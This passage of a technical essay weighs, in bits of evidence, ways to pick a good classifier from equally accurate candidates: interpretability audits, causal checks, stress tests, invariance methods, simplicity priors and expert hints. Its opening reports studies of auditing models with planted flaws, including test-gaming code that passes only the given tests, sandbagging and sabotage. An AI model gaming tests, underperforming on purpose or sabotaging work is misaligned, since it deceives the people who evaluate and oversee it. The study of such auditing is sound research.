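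Tools for looking at a model's internals helped less. Sparse autoencoders, which had worked well in SHIFT, provided little benefit overall. They did help with one model, which was biased against AI regulation. Features about regulation led the agent to ask about it, and the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 audits, up from 1. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often had relevant evidence but did not form the right hypothesis from it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. An auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviours could have named ten at random and succeeded 71% of the time without examining anything, so under this scoring a list of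 possible flaws would have been more useful than any tool.

Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a language model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three bad models and flagged neither of two benign ones, though the bad models had not been trained in concealment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), human auditors at first caught one of two bad models and flagged all three benign ones, so a flag was not useful evidence that a model was bad, although the sample is too small to establish rates.

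If an experiment included no good models, we can still calculate an upper limit on how much evidence a pass gives that a model is good. We assume that every good model would pass and count each missed flaw as a pass.

| Inspection | Bad models passed | Good models passed | Evidence in a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, students before explanations | 10 of 27 verdicts | not tested | at most 1.4 bits |
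| The same students after explanations | 3 of 27 verdicts | not tested | at most 3.2 bits |
| Li and colleagues, question-forming models | 14 of 26 | 45 of 53 | 0.7 bits |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 64.5% of audits | not tested | at most 0.6 bits |
| The same agent with the best tool | 42% of audits | not tested | at most 1.3 bits |
| Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI auditor from 2025 | 3 of 10 | not tested | at most 1.7 bits |
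| Treutlein and colleagues, a person with an AI auditor | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | about 1.9 bits |

The last estimate needs an extra assumption, because a perfect record would otherwise imply unlimited evidence. We assume that all pass rates were equally likely before the test. Given the results, the next good model then has a 3/4 chance of passing and the next bad one a 1/5 chance. A pass therefore carries log₂(3.75) ≈ 1.9 bits, close to the 2 bits from our hypothetical 80/20 inspector. With only five models tested, the true figure could be much higher or lower.

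The limits for the AI auditors may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had to make ten guesses about every model, so it would have reported ten possible flaws even in a model with none planted. Without a test on such models, we cannot tell how often its guesses would lead a developer to reject a good candidate.

### Scoring an explanation by the surprise it leaves

These experiments judge explanations by the verdicts people reach with them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization, scores the explanation itself in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The score has two parts, both in bits:

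total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts the coincidences and free choices in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems once we accept the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output looks like a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106 bits, for a total of 107. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other. Checking this takes 23 bits in all, including the bit for the last gate, and leaves no surprise, because either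 a statement or its negation is always true.

This method also penalizes an explanation that merely lists what happened. A table of all 256 outputs would leave nothing unexplained, but it would take 256 bits to write down. Giving 55 separate reasons for switching off 55 features is a worse explanation than the single observation that all the features are about gender.

ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the method to small trained networks. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise of its explanation is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. One network with 10 parameters picks the smaller of two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation of this accuracy has a total surprise of about 40 bits, which plausibly meets the standard. The largest network that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters, and its researchers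 have not yet managed to understand one with 432.

Choosing a classifier requires much less than a full explanation of how it works. Pythia-70M has about 70 million parameters, and SHIFT left most of what they do unexplained. The researchers only needed to recognize which features concerned gender. Even a full explanation would not have been enough for them to choose, since a classifier that relies on gender could be understood just as well as one that relies on profession.

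## Causal checks and stress tests

An inspector can also find out what a classifier relies on without looking inside it. In a causal check, the inspector changes only a feature of the input that should not affect the answer, and sees whether the answer changes. If a classifier calls the same animal a cow on grass and a camel on sand, it relies on the background. The inspector doesn't need a label to see this, but must first decide that the background should not matter.

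Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the requirement an exact form. Let X be an input, such as a photograph, and Z the thing that should not matter, such as the terrain. X(z) is the photograph we would have had if the terrain had been z and nothing else had differed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

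for all terrains z and z′ and almost all photographs. Nobody has both photographs, so the inspector has to make a substitute, for example by pasting the cow onto sand. The substitute is imperfect, because pasting also alters edges and shadows.

A classifier that gives every input the same answer passes this check perfectly. Veitch and colleagues ended up with one when they penalized a language classifier too heavily for depending on words like "not". Invariance is therefore useful only alongside accuracy, which the classifiers in our candidate pool already have.

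### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, and each requires different knowledge from the person who designs it.

A stratified test divides an ordinary test set into groups and compares accuracy between them. The designer must know which feature to divide by and have it recorded for every example. Each group must also be large enough to estimate accuracy precisely. In the skin-condition study, one skin type had only 109 test images, so its measured accuracy had a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. If the test set contains no cows on sand, a stratified test cannot reveal a background classifier.

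A shifted test measures accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. The designer can alter existing images, for example by adding simulated snow, or collect new ones with a different camera. The designer has to guess well how deployment will differ, but doesn't have to know which cue the classifier is using.

Contrastive tests compare a classifier's answers within matched sets of inputs, as in the pasted-cow check. The designer needs to know what to change and how the change should affect the answer. In one such test, a sentence mentions two people, one identified only by profession, and uses a pronoun for one of them. The rest of the sentence determines which person the pronoun refers to, so switching "he" to "she" should not change the answer. Comparing the two versions shows whether the classifier's answer depends on the pronoun's gender, which an average over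 many sentences could hide.

### How a check splits the pool

Suppose the inspector cuts out ten animals, pastes each onto both grass and sand, and counts how often a candidate's answer changes. Good candidates in our pool are right on 95% of photographs with the usual terrain and 82% of those with unusual terrain. If their errors on the two versions are unrelated, their answers change for about 21% of animals. Bad candidates, which are right on 95% and 5% of these photographs, change their answers for about 90% of animals.

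An inspector who passes candidates with at most five changes will pass 99% of the good ones and about 0.1% of the bad ones. This check supplies nearly all of the 3 bits needed. A rule that allowed no changes would be too strict, because it would reject nine in ten good candidates.

Most checks match the deployment problem less closely. A check that half the pool fails applies 1 bit of selection. If all 8 good candidates are among the 32 that pass, the share of good candidates doubles to 25%, and the expected accuracy of a candidate picked at random from those 32 rises from 63.75% to 67.5%. If only 6 good candidates pass, the check supplies 0.58 of the 3 bits needed, and expected accuracy is 65.6%. If 4 pass, expected accuracy doesn't change, and if 2 pass, it falls to 61.9%.

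*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 106 benchmarks of how closely image models resemble human vision with the models' accuracy under adversarial attack, where images are altered slightly to cause errors. The correlations varied widely. Benchmarks of human-like behaviour often correlated negatively with accuracy under stronger attacks, while many of the benchmarks with strong positive correlations measured how much a model relies on texture. A developer who chose the models that behaved most like people might therefore have discarded the ones that resist attacks better.

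### Two checks that overlap

Suppose the developer has two checks, each of which passes 32 of the 64 candidates, including all 8 good ones. Each check alone supplies 1 bit. Each also lets through 24 bad candidates, and the fewer bad candidates pass both checks, the more bits the two supply together.

| Bad candidates that pass both | Candidates left | Bits from both checks | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
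| 24 | 32 | 1 | 67.5% |
| 18 | 26 | 1.3 | 69.2% |
| 10.3 (average if failures are unrelated) | 18.3 | 1.8 | 73.1% |
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 90% |

The top row could describe two checks, recolouring the ground and turning the whole photograph grey. Both catch candidates that rely on the ground's colour and miss those that rely on its texture, so the second check catches no additional candidates.

In the bottom row, the developer changes the ground's colour in one check and its texture in the other. If 24 of the bad candidates use only texture, 24 use only colour and 8 use both, every bad candidate fails at least one check, so two checks that supply 1 bit each on their own supply 3 bits together. If bad candidates' failures on the two checks were unrelated, the total would be less than 2 bits, because the first check leaves a pool with a higher share of good candidates, and the second removes only 43%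 of it.

The developer can measure this overlap without labels. The second check adds log₂(A/B) bits of selection, where A is the number of candidates that pass the first check and B is the number that pass both.

Different checks on real networks can overlap very little. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with different seeds. Accuracy on one kind of corrupted photograph, such as pixelated ones, was at most weakly correlated with accuracy on another, such as low-contrast ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero, though with 50 networks a correlation of 0.2 could easily go undetected. If the scores are unrelated, requiring a network to be in the top quarter on both corruptions amounts to 4 bits of selection, and about three of the 50 would qualify.

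The lack of overlap also suggests that these networks have no general robustness that one well-chosen test could detect. If doing well on pixelated images does not predict doing well on low-contrast ones, there is little reason to expect it to predict accuracy under a third, untested change.

### Which way the cause runs

Sometimes a developer cannot make matched pairs but has a record of Z for each example. For this case, Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that an invariant classifier must satisfy in ordinary data. Which condition applies depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

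The animal in front of the camera causes the picture, so in our example the label causes the input. Among animals of the same kind, the classifier's answer should then not depend on the terrain. An invariant classifier calls cows "cow" equally often on grass and on sand, and a stratified test can measure whether it does.

In online reviews, the text can instead cause the label, because readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it. Suppose people who buy books both write more cheerful reviews and vote "helpful" more readily. Cheerfulness and helpfulness are then correlated through a shared cause, and an invariant classifier's predictions should be independent of cheerfulness across all reviews.

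A test that applies the wrong condition can reject the best classifier. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A perfect animal classifier would answer "cow" for 90% of the grass photographs and 10% of the sand ones, so it would fail a test that required its answers to be independent of terrain across all photographs. When Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on product reviews to satisfy the wrong condition, some became more sensitive to swapped adjectives than classifiers trained normally.

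Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it concerns only proportions. A candidate that misclassifies a tenth of the cows on grass and a different tenth on sand satisfies it, even though moving a cow between grass and sand can change the prediction.

The same paper proves when invariance helps in deployment. The proof assumes that the causal relationships and label proportions stay the same, and that only the non-causal link between label and terrain changes. If the label causes the input, the invariant classifier with the lowest training loss also has the lowest deployment loss of any invariant classifier. If the input causes the label, the proof needs further assumptions, including that the link between Z and the label is purely spurious. A non-invariant classifier may still do better when Z affects something useful. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write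 a longer and more helpful review, and an invariant classifier ignores that information even if it would improve predictions in every setting.

### Checks across several environments

The developer may not know what Z is. One way around this is to use data from several environments, meaning sets of examples collected under different conditions. A link that varies between environments, like the one between cows and green pasture, is suspect even if nobody has thought of pasture.

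Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), by Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. Misleading features can pass this test when combined. Suppose grass and sunny weather help tell cows from camels. They predict cows with strengths of 3 and 1 in one country and 1 and 3 in another, with equal noise. Their sum has a strength of 4 in both countries, so it looks as stable as the animal's shape. In a third country, where the strengths are 1 and −2, the sum has a strength of −1 and predicts camels instead.

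*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how many environments it takes to rule out every such combination. Each environment imposes one linear equation on the weights of the misleading features. With d features and at most d environments, the equations generally have a solution, and the resulting classifier has a lower training loss than one that uses only the stable features. With more than d environments, the classifier can use only the stable features. In the example, d is 2, so it takes three countries to rule out the misleading features.

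The proof assumes two categories, unlimited examples from each environment, and a record of which environment each example came from. It also assumes that the features are normally distributed, that the stable ones behave the same way in every environment, and that the input is a linear mixture of the features. Photographs are not linear mixtures. Without that assumption, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that matches the ideal one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, yet relies on misleading features for almost all inputs from sufficiently unfamiliar environments. To prevent this, the training environments would have to cover nearly the whole range of possible environments, and then ordinary training should do about as well.

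*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of environments needed from linear to logarithmic in d. In each round, the algorithm takes a few unused environments and keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose variances and correlations, given the label, are the same across those environments. A combination that matches by coincidence in one group of environments is unlikely to match in the next, so each round removes a constant fraction of the misleading features. For 1,000 misleading features, the linear requirement is more than 1,000 environments, while log₂ 1,000 is about 10. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so the actual number could be several times larger than 10.

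Chen and colleagues keep the assumptions of a linear mixture, bell curves and unlimited examples. They also assume that the developer knows the number of stable features, and that the correlations among the misleading features contain independent random variation in each environment. Under the same assumptions, ordinary training and IRM can still fail with d or fewer environments.

Extra environments don't help every method. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that the practical version of IRM can miss the right classifier even with infinitely many environments. But Arjovsky and colleagues often needed only two in their experiments, although their theorem requires a number that grows with the number of parameters in the representation.

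These counts apply to a training method that has to exclude every misleading rule it could learn, but a developer with 64 finished candidates only has to exclude the 56 bad ones. Labels for some photographs from one new place with unfamiliar terrain could be enough to do that.

### Do the checks predict accuracy in deployment?

Causal checks and stress tests can help identify classifiers that hold up on new data when the test matches the way the data changes. In one experiment by Veitch and colleagues, the helpfulness label matched the sentiment of a review in 30% of training examples, so ordinary classifiers learned to use sentiment in reverse. When the match rose to 80% in the test data, these classifiers did worse than guessing. Classifiers trained to satisfy the right condition held up better, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. *Can predictive models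 be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a causally constrained model had a higher error on familiar data and a lower one on unfamiliar data.

Harder tests produced less encouraging results. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. They held out one environment, trained on the others with nine methods, and chose the best of 20 settings for each method. Each choice among 20 settings provides up to 4.3 bits of selection. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

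They compared three ways of choosing a classifier. The first used accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The second left out each training environment in turn, measured accuracy on it, and then retrained with the best settings on all the training environments. The third used labels from the hidden environment, which a developer would not normally have. The table shows average accuracy in the hidden environments.

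| Basis for choosing | Ordinary training, all seven datasets | Ordinary training without Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 67.0% | 69.5% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one environment | 63.8% | 68.7% | 36.3% |
| Labels from the hidden environment | 68.9% | 70.7% | 70.2% |

Selecting classifiers by their accuracy on a left-out environment, which is a shifted test, worked worse than selecting them by plain held-out accuracy. Most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading cue. The last column shows how much worse a poor choice can be. Some of IRM's 20 settings worked well on Colored MNIST, but neither of the selection methods that lacked labels from the hidden environment found them.

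For any given way of choosing among models, no method beat ordinary training by more than about one point on average. This is weak evidence against causal checks because, as *Spawrious* (2023) argues, only one of these datasets, Colored MNIST, was built around a misleading cue. On medical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant gains from the specialized methods only when the misleading link was extreme. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022), however, found that choosing models by tests of conditional independence worked better than choosing them by held-out accuracy.

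In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) chose one trained network from each of 26 sets before seeing its results on corrupted images. They counted a choice as a success if it was among the fifth of networks that lost the least accuracy between training and corrupted images. Choosing at random succeeded 20% of the time, and choosing by held-out accuracy succeeded 58% of the time. The best measure, how strongly a network's output responds to tiny changes in the input, succeeded 65% of the time.

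Held-out accuracy supplied 1.5 of the 2.3 bits needed, and the sensitivity measure supplied 1.7. The difference is 17 successes against 15, which could easily be chance. Unlike the networks in our pool, these networks also differed in held-out accuracy, and a network can lose little accuracy because its accuracy was already low.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, studied a pool closer to ours. From each training run, they took the saved versions of a network within half a point of the best held-out accuracy and chose the one with the most reliable probabilities on familiar data. Across 360 runs, this made the probabilities more reliable in the unfamiliar environment but did not clearly improve accuracy there, which changed by an average of +0.21 points (95% interval −0.06 to +0.50). When they dropped the accuracy requirement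 and minimized one measure of unreliability alone, they usually ended up choosing, on one dataset, the network as it was before training, which was about 3% accurate.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only training data can always pick the most accurate network. If two networks disagree about some input, the first could be correct in one deployment consisting entirely of that input, and the second could be correct in another. The training data would be the same in both cases, so any check that does better than chance must assume something about how deployment will differ from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that such assumptions cannot be tested in advance.

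### The cue nobody tested

Suppose the pasted-animal check leaves exactly the 8 candidates that ignore the background, but 6 of them rely on a watermark that deployment photographs lack, so they score 60% in deployment. Only 2 of the original 64 candidates are then good. The developer needed 5 bits to isolate them, and the check supplied only 3, even though it worked as intended. A candidate picked at random from the 8 will score 67.5% on average, while the developer expects 90%, and repeating the check on more animals won't reveal the mistake.

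Collecting data in a new way offers some protection, because it can alter cues the designer has not thought of. In the study of diabetic eye disease, D'Amour and colleagues compared two classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers' stated probabilities matched the true rates of disease almost equally well on each of the four cameras used in training, but how well they matched differed markedly on a fifth. A test stratified by the four training cameras would have passed both classifiers. Testing on the fifth camera revealed the difference without anyone having to know which property of its images caused it.

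Statistical adjustment usually misses such cues. A common method gives extra weight to training examples that resemble deployment, but it can only use differences that someone has recorded or that the model can represent. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, calculate how much harm the remaining differences could do:

worst-case loss = adjusted loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

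The developer can estimate σ and ν from labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. σ measures how poorly the known variables predict the model's errors, and ν measures how heavily the training data need reweighting. The other three factors describe the unknown variables. C_Y measures how well they explain the errors, C_D measures how much they add to the difference between training and deployment, and ρ measures how closely those two effects coincide. If any of these three is zero, the unknown variables do no harm on average.

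For example, suppose a classifier has an adjusted error of 10%, σ = 0.3 and ν = 1.5. If C_Y and C_D are both 0.3 and ρ has its maximum value of 1, the worst-case error is about 14%. Nobody can measure C_Y, C_D or ρ without deployment labels, so Lin and colleagues suggest using the influence of known variables to judge what values are plausible. The method also assumes that every kind of input in deployment had some chance of appearing in training. A collection procedure that can only produce cows on grass and camels on sand violates that assumption, so the formula gives no valid limit on the error.

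## Prior knowledge expressed in bits

Pasting a cow onto sand is a useful check only because someone has already decided that the background should not matter. They based that decision on what they already knew, not on the training photographs. Statisticians call such knowledge a prior when it is expressed as a probability for each possibility before seeing the data.

A prior can be converted into bits, because a possibility with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to specify. Suppose a person prefers the rule "go by the animal" to the rule "go by the background" by 8 to 1. The probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9, so the two rules take 0.17 and 3.17 bits. The 3-bit difference is the strength of the preference. It gives the person a head start if the preference is right, but otherwise they need 3 bits of evidence to get back to even odds.

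That is slightly less than the information in one label for a photograph on which a good and a bad candidate disagree. The good candidate is right on 91% of such photographs, so the label provides log₂(91/9) = 3.3 bits.

With no preference, each rule takes 1 bit to specify. The 8-to-1 preference saves 0.83 bits if it is right and adds 2.17 if it is wrong, so people who state such odds must be right at least 72% of the time to use fewer bits on average than someone with no preference.

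A developer who prefers one rule still needs a check to find out which candidates use it. For example, a developer may be certain that the animal matters but not know which of 64 trained networks use it. The prior and the check together supply 3 bits, so counting 3 for each would count the same bits twice.

### Simplicity as a prior

The preference for simpler explanations, known as Occam's razor, seems to apply to every problem. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978, measures this preference in bits. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains the idea with three sequences of 10,000 zeros and ones. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The third has about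 four times as many zeros as ones, and a code that exploits this proportion can shorten it to about 7,200 bits. Any regularity in data allows a shorter description, so MDL treats learning as compression.

To choose a hypothesis H for data D, the simplest version of MDL minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. For a classifier, L(D|H) is roughly the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes on the training labels.

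Short descriptions and high probabilities are both scarce. There are only two strings of one bit and four of two bits, and at most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more. Grünwald shows that, apart from rounding, every probability distribution P corresponds to a code with lengths −log₂ P, and every code to a distribution. Choosing a language for describing classifiers therefore amounts to choosing a prior, and each extra bit of description halves a classifier's prior probability.

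In the strict collection, where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the animal rule and the background rule both fit perfectly. L(D|H) is then the same for both, so the choice between them depends only on L(H), however many photographs there are.

### The choice of language

L(H) depends on the language used to describe H. In English, "name the animal" is about as short as "name the ground". In a language of pixel values, comparing the amounts of green and beige might take one line of code, while recognizing a cow might take thousands. A preference for simplicity is therefore neutral between the two rules in English but strongly favours the background rule in the pixel language.

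Grünwald accepts this objection for the simplest version of MDL, where a hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. For general-purpose programming languages, a theorem guarantees that the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data in any two languages differ by at most a constant, which does not depend on the data. But Grünwald notes that the theorem is of little help with small samples. It is of little help here too, because a constant of a few hundred bits could easily reverse a preference of 3 bits.

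Grünwald's main reply is that modern, "refined" MDL avoids describing individual hypotheses. It assigns one code to a whole family, such as all second-degree polynomials, and measures the family's complexity by the logarithm of the number of distinguishable hypotheses it contains. This can separate families that look equally simple. For example, Stevens' and Fechner's formulas for how strong a stimulus feels each have two adjustable numbers, but Stevens' formula can fit more patterns. As a result, it fitted better 67% of the time even when researchers generated small samples from Fechner's formula. Refined MDL gives Stevens' formula a larger complexity penalty, however the formulas are written. Grünwald concedes that some arbitrariness returns when there are infinitely many families, but he considers it far milder and says that rival methods share it.

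This reply does not help a developer choose from our pool. All 64 candidates have the same architecture, so they belong to one family, and they fit the data equally well. To rank them by simplicity, the developer again has to describe individual classifiers in a language that somebody chose.

Another objection is that the razor is false. One critic asks, "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Grünwald answers that preferring simple models is a strategy for learning from limited data and doesn't imply a belief that the world is simple. If the true relationship is an exponential curve, which no polynomial matches exactly, MDL will choose polynomials of increasing degree as data accumulate, and they will get closer to the curve. However, this defence concerns future data from the same source, so it gives no reason to expect the simpler of two classifiers to do better on cows in the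 desert.

### When the shortcut is the simpler rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict which rule a neural network will learn. Their idealized learner picks the classifier with the smallest value of

L + N × D,

where L is the classifier's description length, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. With few examples L dominates and the simplest rule wins. With many examples D dominates and the most predictive rule wins.

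Suppose the animal rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the background rule. If the background rule is right on 90% of training photographs and the animal rule on 95%, the animal rule saves about 0.18 bits per label, which offsets its longer description after about 55,000 photographs. If both are right on 95%, with equally reliable probabilities, the animal rule saves nothing per label and never offsets its longer description. The candidates in our pool fit the training data equally well in this sense, so the simpler rule would stay ahead however much more data of the same kind we added.

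A preference for simple rules can also protect a classifier from learning a complex shortcut. Suppose each photograph has a watermark that shows where it was taken, and therefore how far to trust the green background. A classifier that memorized the watermarks would be the most accurate on training data but could fail in a new country. Its description is long, so the learner adopts it only when N is large. Marty and colleagues conclude that some problems have a range of training-set sizes in which the learner has enough data to reject the simple shortcut but too little to adopt the complex one. They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a watermark drawn from a set of random patterns. Using more patterns made the watermark rule longer to describe. The networks moved between rules in the order the theory predicted.

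A developer who prefers simple candidates can therefore gain or lose accuracy. Consider a developer who is eight times as likely to pick each simple candidate in our pool as each complex one. If the 8 good candidates are the simple ones, the chance of picking a good one rises from 12.5% to 53%, and expected accuracy rises from 63.75% to 76%. If the 56 bad candidates are the simple ones, the chance falls to 1.8% and expected accuracy to 60.5%. The loss is smaller than the gain only because most of the pool is bad, and it would be larger than the gain in a pool of mostly good candidates.

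Telling which case applies requires knowledge of the task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) lists shortcut learning among the situations where a preference for simple functions is already known to do harm, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines whether the role of this preference differs between types of image task.

### Knowledge that training already supplies

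Even a correct prior adds nothing if the training procedure has already applied it. Neural networks favour simple functions before training. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) generated ten-symbol sequences from randomly initialised language models. Simple repeating patterns came up far more often than complicated sequences.

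Our pool contains seven background candidates for every animal candidate. If background candidates are more common because their rule is simpler, training has already applied a preference for simplicity worth log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. A developer who then favours simple candidates by 8 to 1 applies the same preference again and raises the odds against a good choice to 56 to 1. If instead all the candidates are about equally simple, choosing by simplicity has no effect.

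Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, provide a way to separate the two kinds of knowledge. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a learner generalize beyond its examples. They define the amount a task still requires as

−log(probability that a randomly drawn hypothesis has a test error of at most ε).

This is our log₂(1/q) when the logarithm is base 2, ε is the threshold for a good candidate, and the test uses deployment inputs. Its value depends on where the hypotheses come from. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) draws them evenly from everything that fits the training data, which measures all the prior knowledge the task requires. Drawing them from the output of a particular training procedure measures only the prior knowledge that procedure doesn't supply.

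For example, suppose one in 2^1,000 of the functions that fit the photographs would be good in deployment, and the architecture and training algorithm raise that share to one in eight. They supply 997 of the 1,000 bits needed, leaving 3. The 997 bits are also largely human knowledge, since people designed the architecture, but all 64 candidates share them, so they don't help anyone choose among the candidates. Boopathy and colleagues find that neural networks contain much more inductive bias than other flexible kinds of model.

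Their method can also estimate q when good candidates are too rare to appear in a sample. It fits a smooth curve to the test errors of the sampled models and extrapolates to lower errors. This would work badly for a pool like ours, where the good candidates form a separate cluster. A curve fitted to candidates that all score about 60% would assign almost no probability to a score of 90%, so it would greatly overstate the bits needed.

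### Can a program choose the architecture?

The choice of architecture is often the clearest example of expert judgment in machine learning. "No free lunch" theorems seem to make such judgment indispensable. According to one of them, every learning algorithm is right on half of unseen examples, on average, across all possible ways of labelling inputs with two categories. A person would then have to match the algorithm to the problem.

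Goldblum and colleagues reject this conclusion because real data are nothing like an average over all possible labellings. Almost all such labellings are incompressible, whereas real ones are highly structured, and different fields share much of that structure. Even image networks did well on tables of data such as airline delays, with each column treated as a pixel.

They also argue that a program can make the expert's choice by trying the options. Choosing among 100 million models takes 26.6 bits. With 20,000 labelled validation examples, they calculate that the chosen model's validation and test errors will differ by less than 3.4 percentage points with 99% probability, though their formula gives about 2.4. In another experiment, they avoided having to choose between a small network that did well on small datasets and a large one that did well on large datasets. They combined the two,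 with a penalty that favoured the small one, and the combination did well on both small and large datasets.

This is a good argument that people are not needed to choose architectures for accuracy on familiar data. It does not apply to our pool, where all the candidates have equal held-out accuracy. Also, 26.6 is the number of bits needed to name a model, which can be tiny compared with the effect of the choice. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model whose code fits in 280 characters, or 2,240 bits at 8 bits per character. That code can rule out an enormous number of functions that would fit the training images but fail on new ones.

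### Hints

In the 1990s, Yaser Abu-Mostafa developed a general method for adding human knowledge to training. *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) defines a hint as a property that the right function is known to have or, formally, as a set of functions that includes the right one. A hint might be that a picture and its mirror image have the same label, that the output never falls as a certain input rises, or that the answer for some input lies in a known range.

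Each hint generates its own examples. For the mirror hint, the program takes a picture x and its mirror image x′ and penalizes the current classifier g by (g(x) − g(x′))². Neither picture needs a label. Abu-Mostafa treats the ordinary training examples as another hint, and the algorithm switches between hints so that it neglects none of them.

If all the functions under consideration are equally plausible, a hint satisfied by a share s of them provides log₂(1/s) bits. For example, there are 2^2,000 ways to assign one of two labels to each of 1,000 pictures and their mirror images. The hint that a picture and its mirror image have the same label leaves 2^1,000 of these, so it provides 1,000 bits. The same hint may provide no bits when choosing from a pool of trained classifiers, because candidates trained on mirrored pictures will probably all satisfy it.

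Abu-Mostafa, in *How Hints Affect Learning*, distinguishes hints from a general preference for simplicity. Unlike a true hint, a preference for simplicity can exclude the right function, because it does not rest on any known fact about that function. But strictly enforcing a false hint gives the right function a prior probability of zero, and no amount of data can then recover it.

A softer version limits the harm if the prior knowledge is wrong. In *Monotonicity Hints*, Sill and Abu-Mostafa predicted which of 666 credit card applicants would default, using the hint that the risk should move in only one direction as each of six features rises. They gave each network a prior probability proportional to e^(−λE), where E measures how badly the network violates the hint, and set λ to 5,000. An ordinary network had an E of 0.0051, and one trained with the hint had an E of 0.00002. The prior therefore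 favoured the second by about 25 nats, or 37 bits. Sill and Abu-Mostafa chose λ somewhat arbitrarily, so the 37 bits reflect how firmly they enforced the hint, not how certain anyone was of it.

Averaged over 200 random splits of the data, test error was 24.6% for the ordinary network, 23.4% when training stopped early to prevent overfitting, and 21.8% with the hint. Human knowledge supplied only the idea that each feature moves the risk in a consistent direction, up or down. The meanings of the features were confidential, so Sill and Abu-Mostafa took the six directions, worth 6 bits, from a linear model trained on the same data.

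Hints can also substitute for examples. Abu-Mostafa (1993), in *Hints and the VC Dimension*, estimates how many examples a learner needs to learn a hint. Ratsaby and Maiorov (1998), in *On the Value of Partial Information for Learning from Examples*, derive a trade-off for smooth functions between the number of facts known about the right function and the number of random examples. Their framework assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, so the trade-off would not apply to our pool, where one true hint about the background could help more than a million photographs of cows on grass.

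### Clinicians' knowledge as constraints

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested hints of this kind in medicine in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They trained models to predict ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. The models sometimes predicted better survival at a more advanced stage of cancer, with everything else equal, which contradicts clinical experience.

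The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival. After discussing the majority answers with their main clinical collaborator, they chose nine features for which an increase should only lower survival, including age, tumour stage and the blood level of prostate-specific antigen. They then trained pairs of models made of many small decision trees, with the nine constraints applied to one model in each pair.

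Trained on 68,345 patients, both models had an AUC of 0.77, so each ranked a random survivor above a random non-survivor 77% of the time. To see when the constraints helped, the researchers also trained both kinds of model on 300 random samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 patients, but with larger samples the two kinds did not visibly differ.

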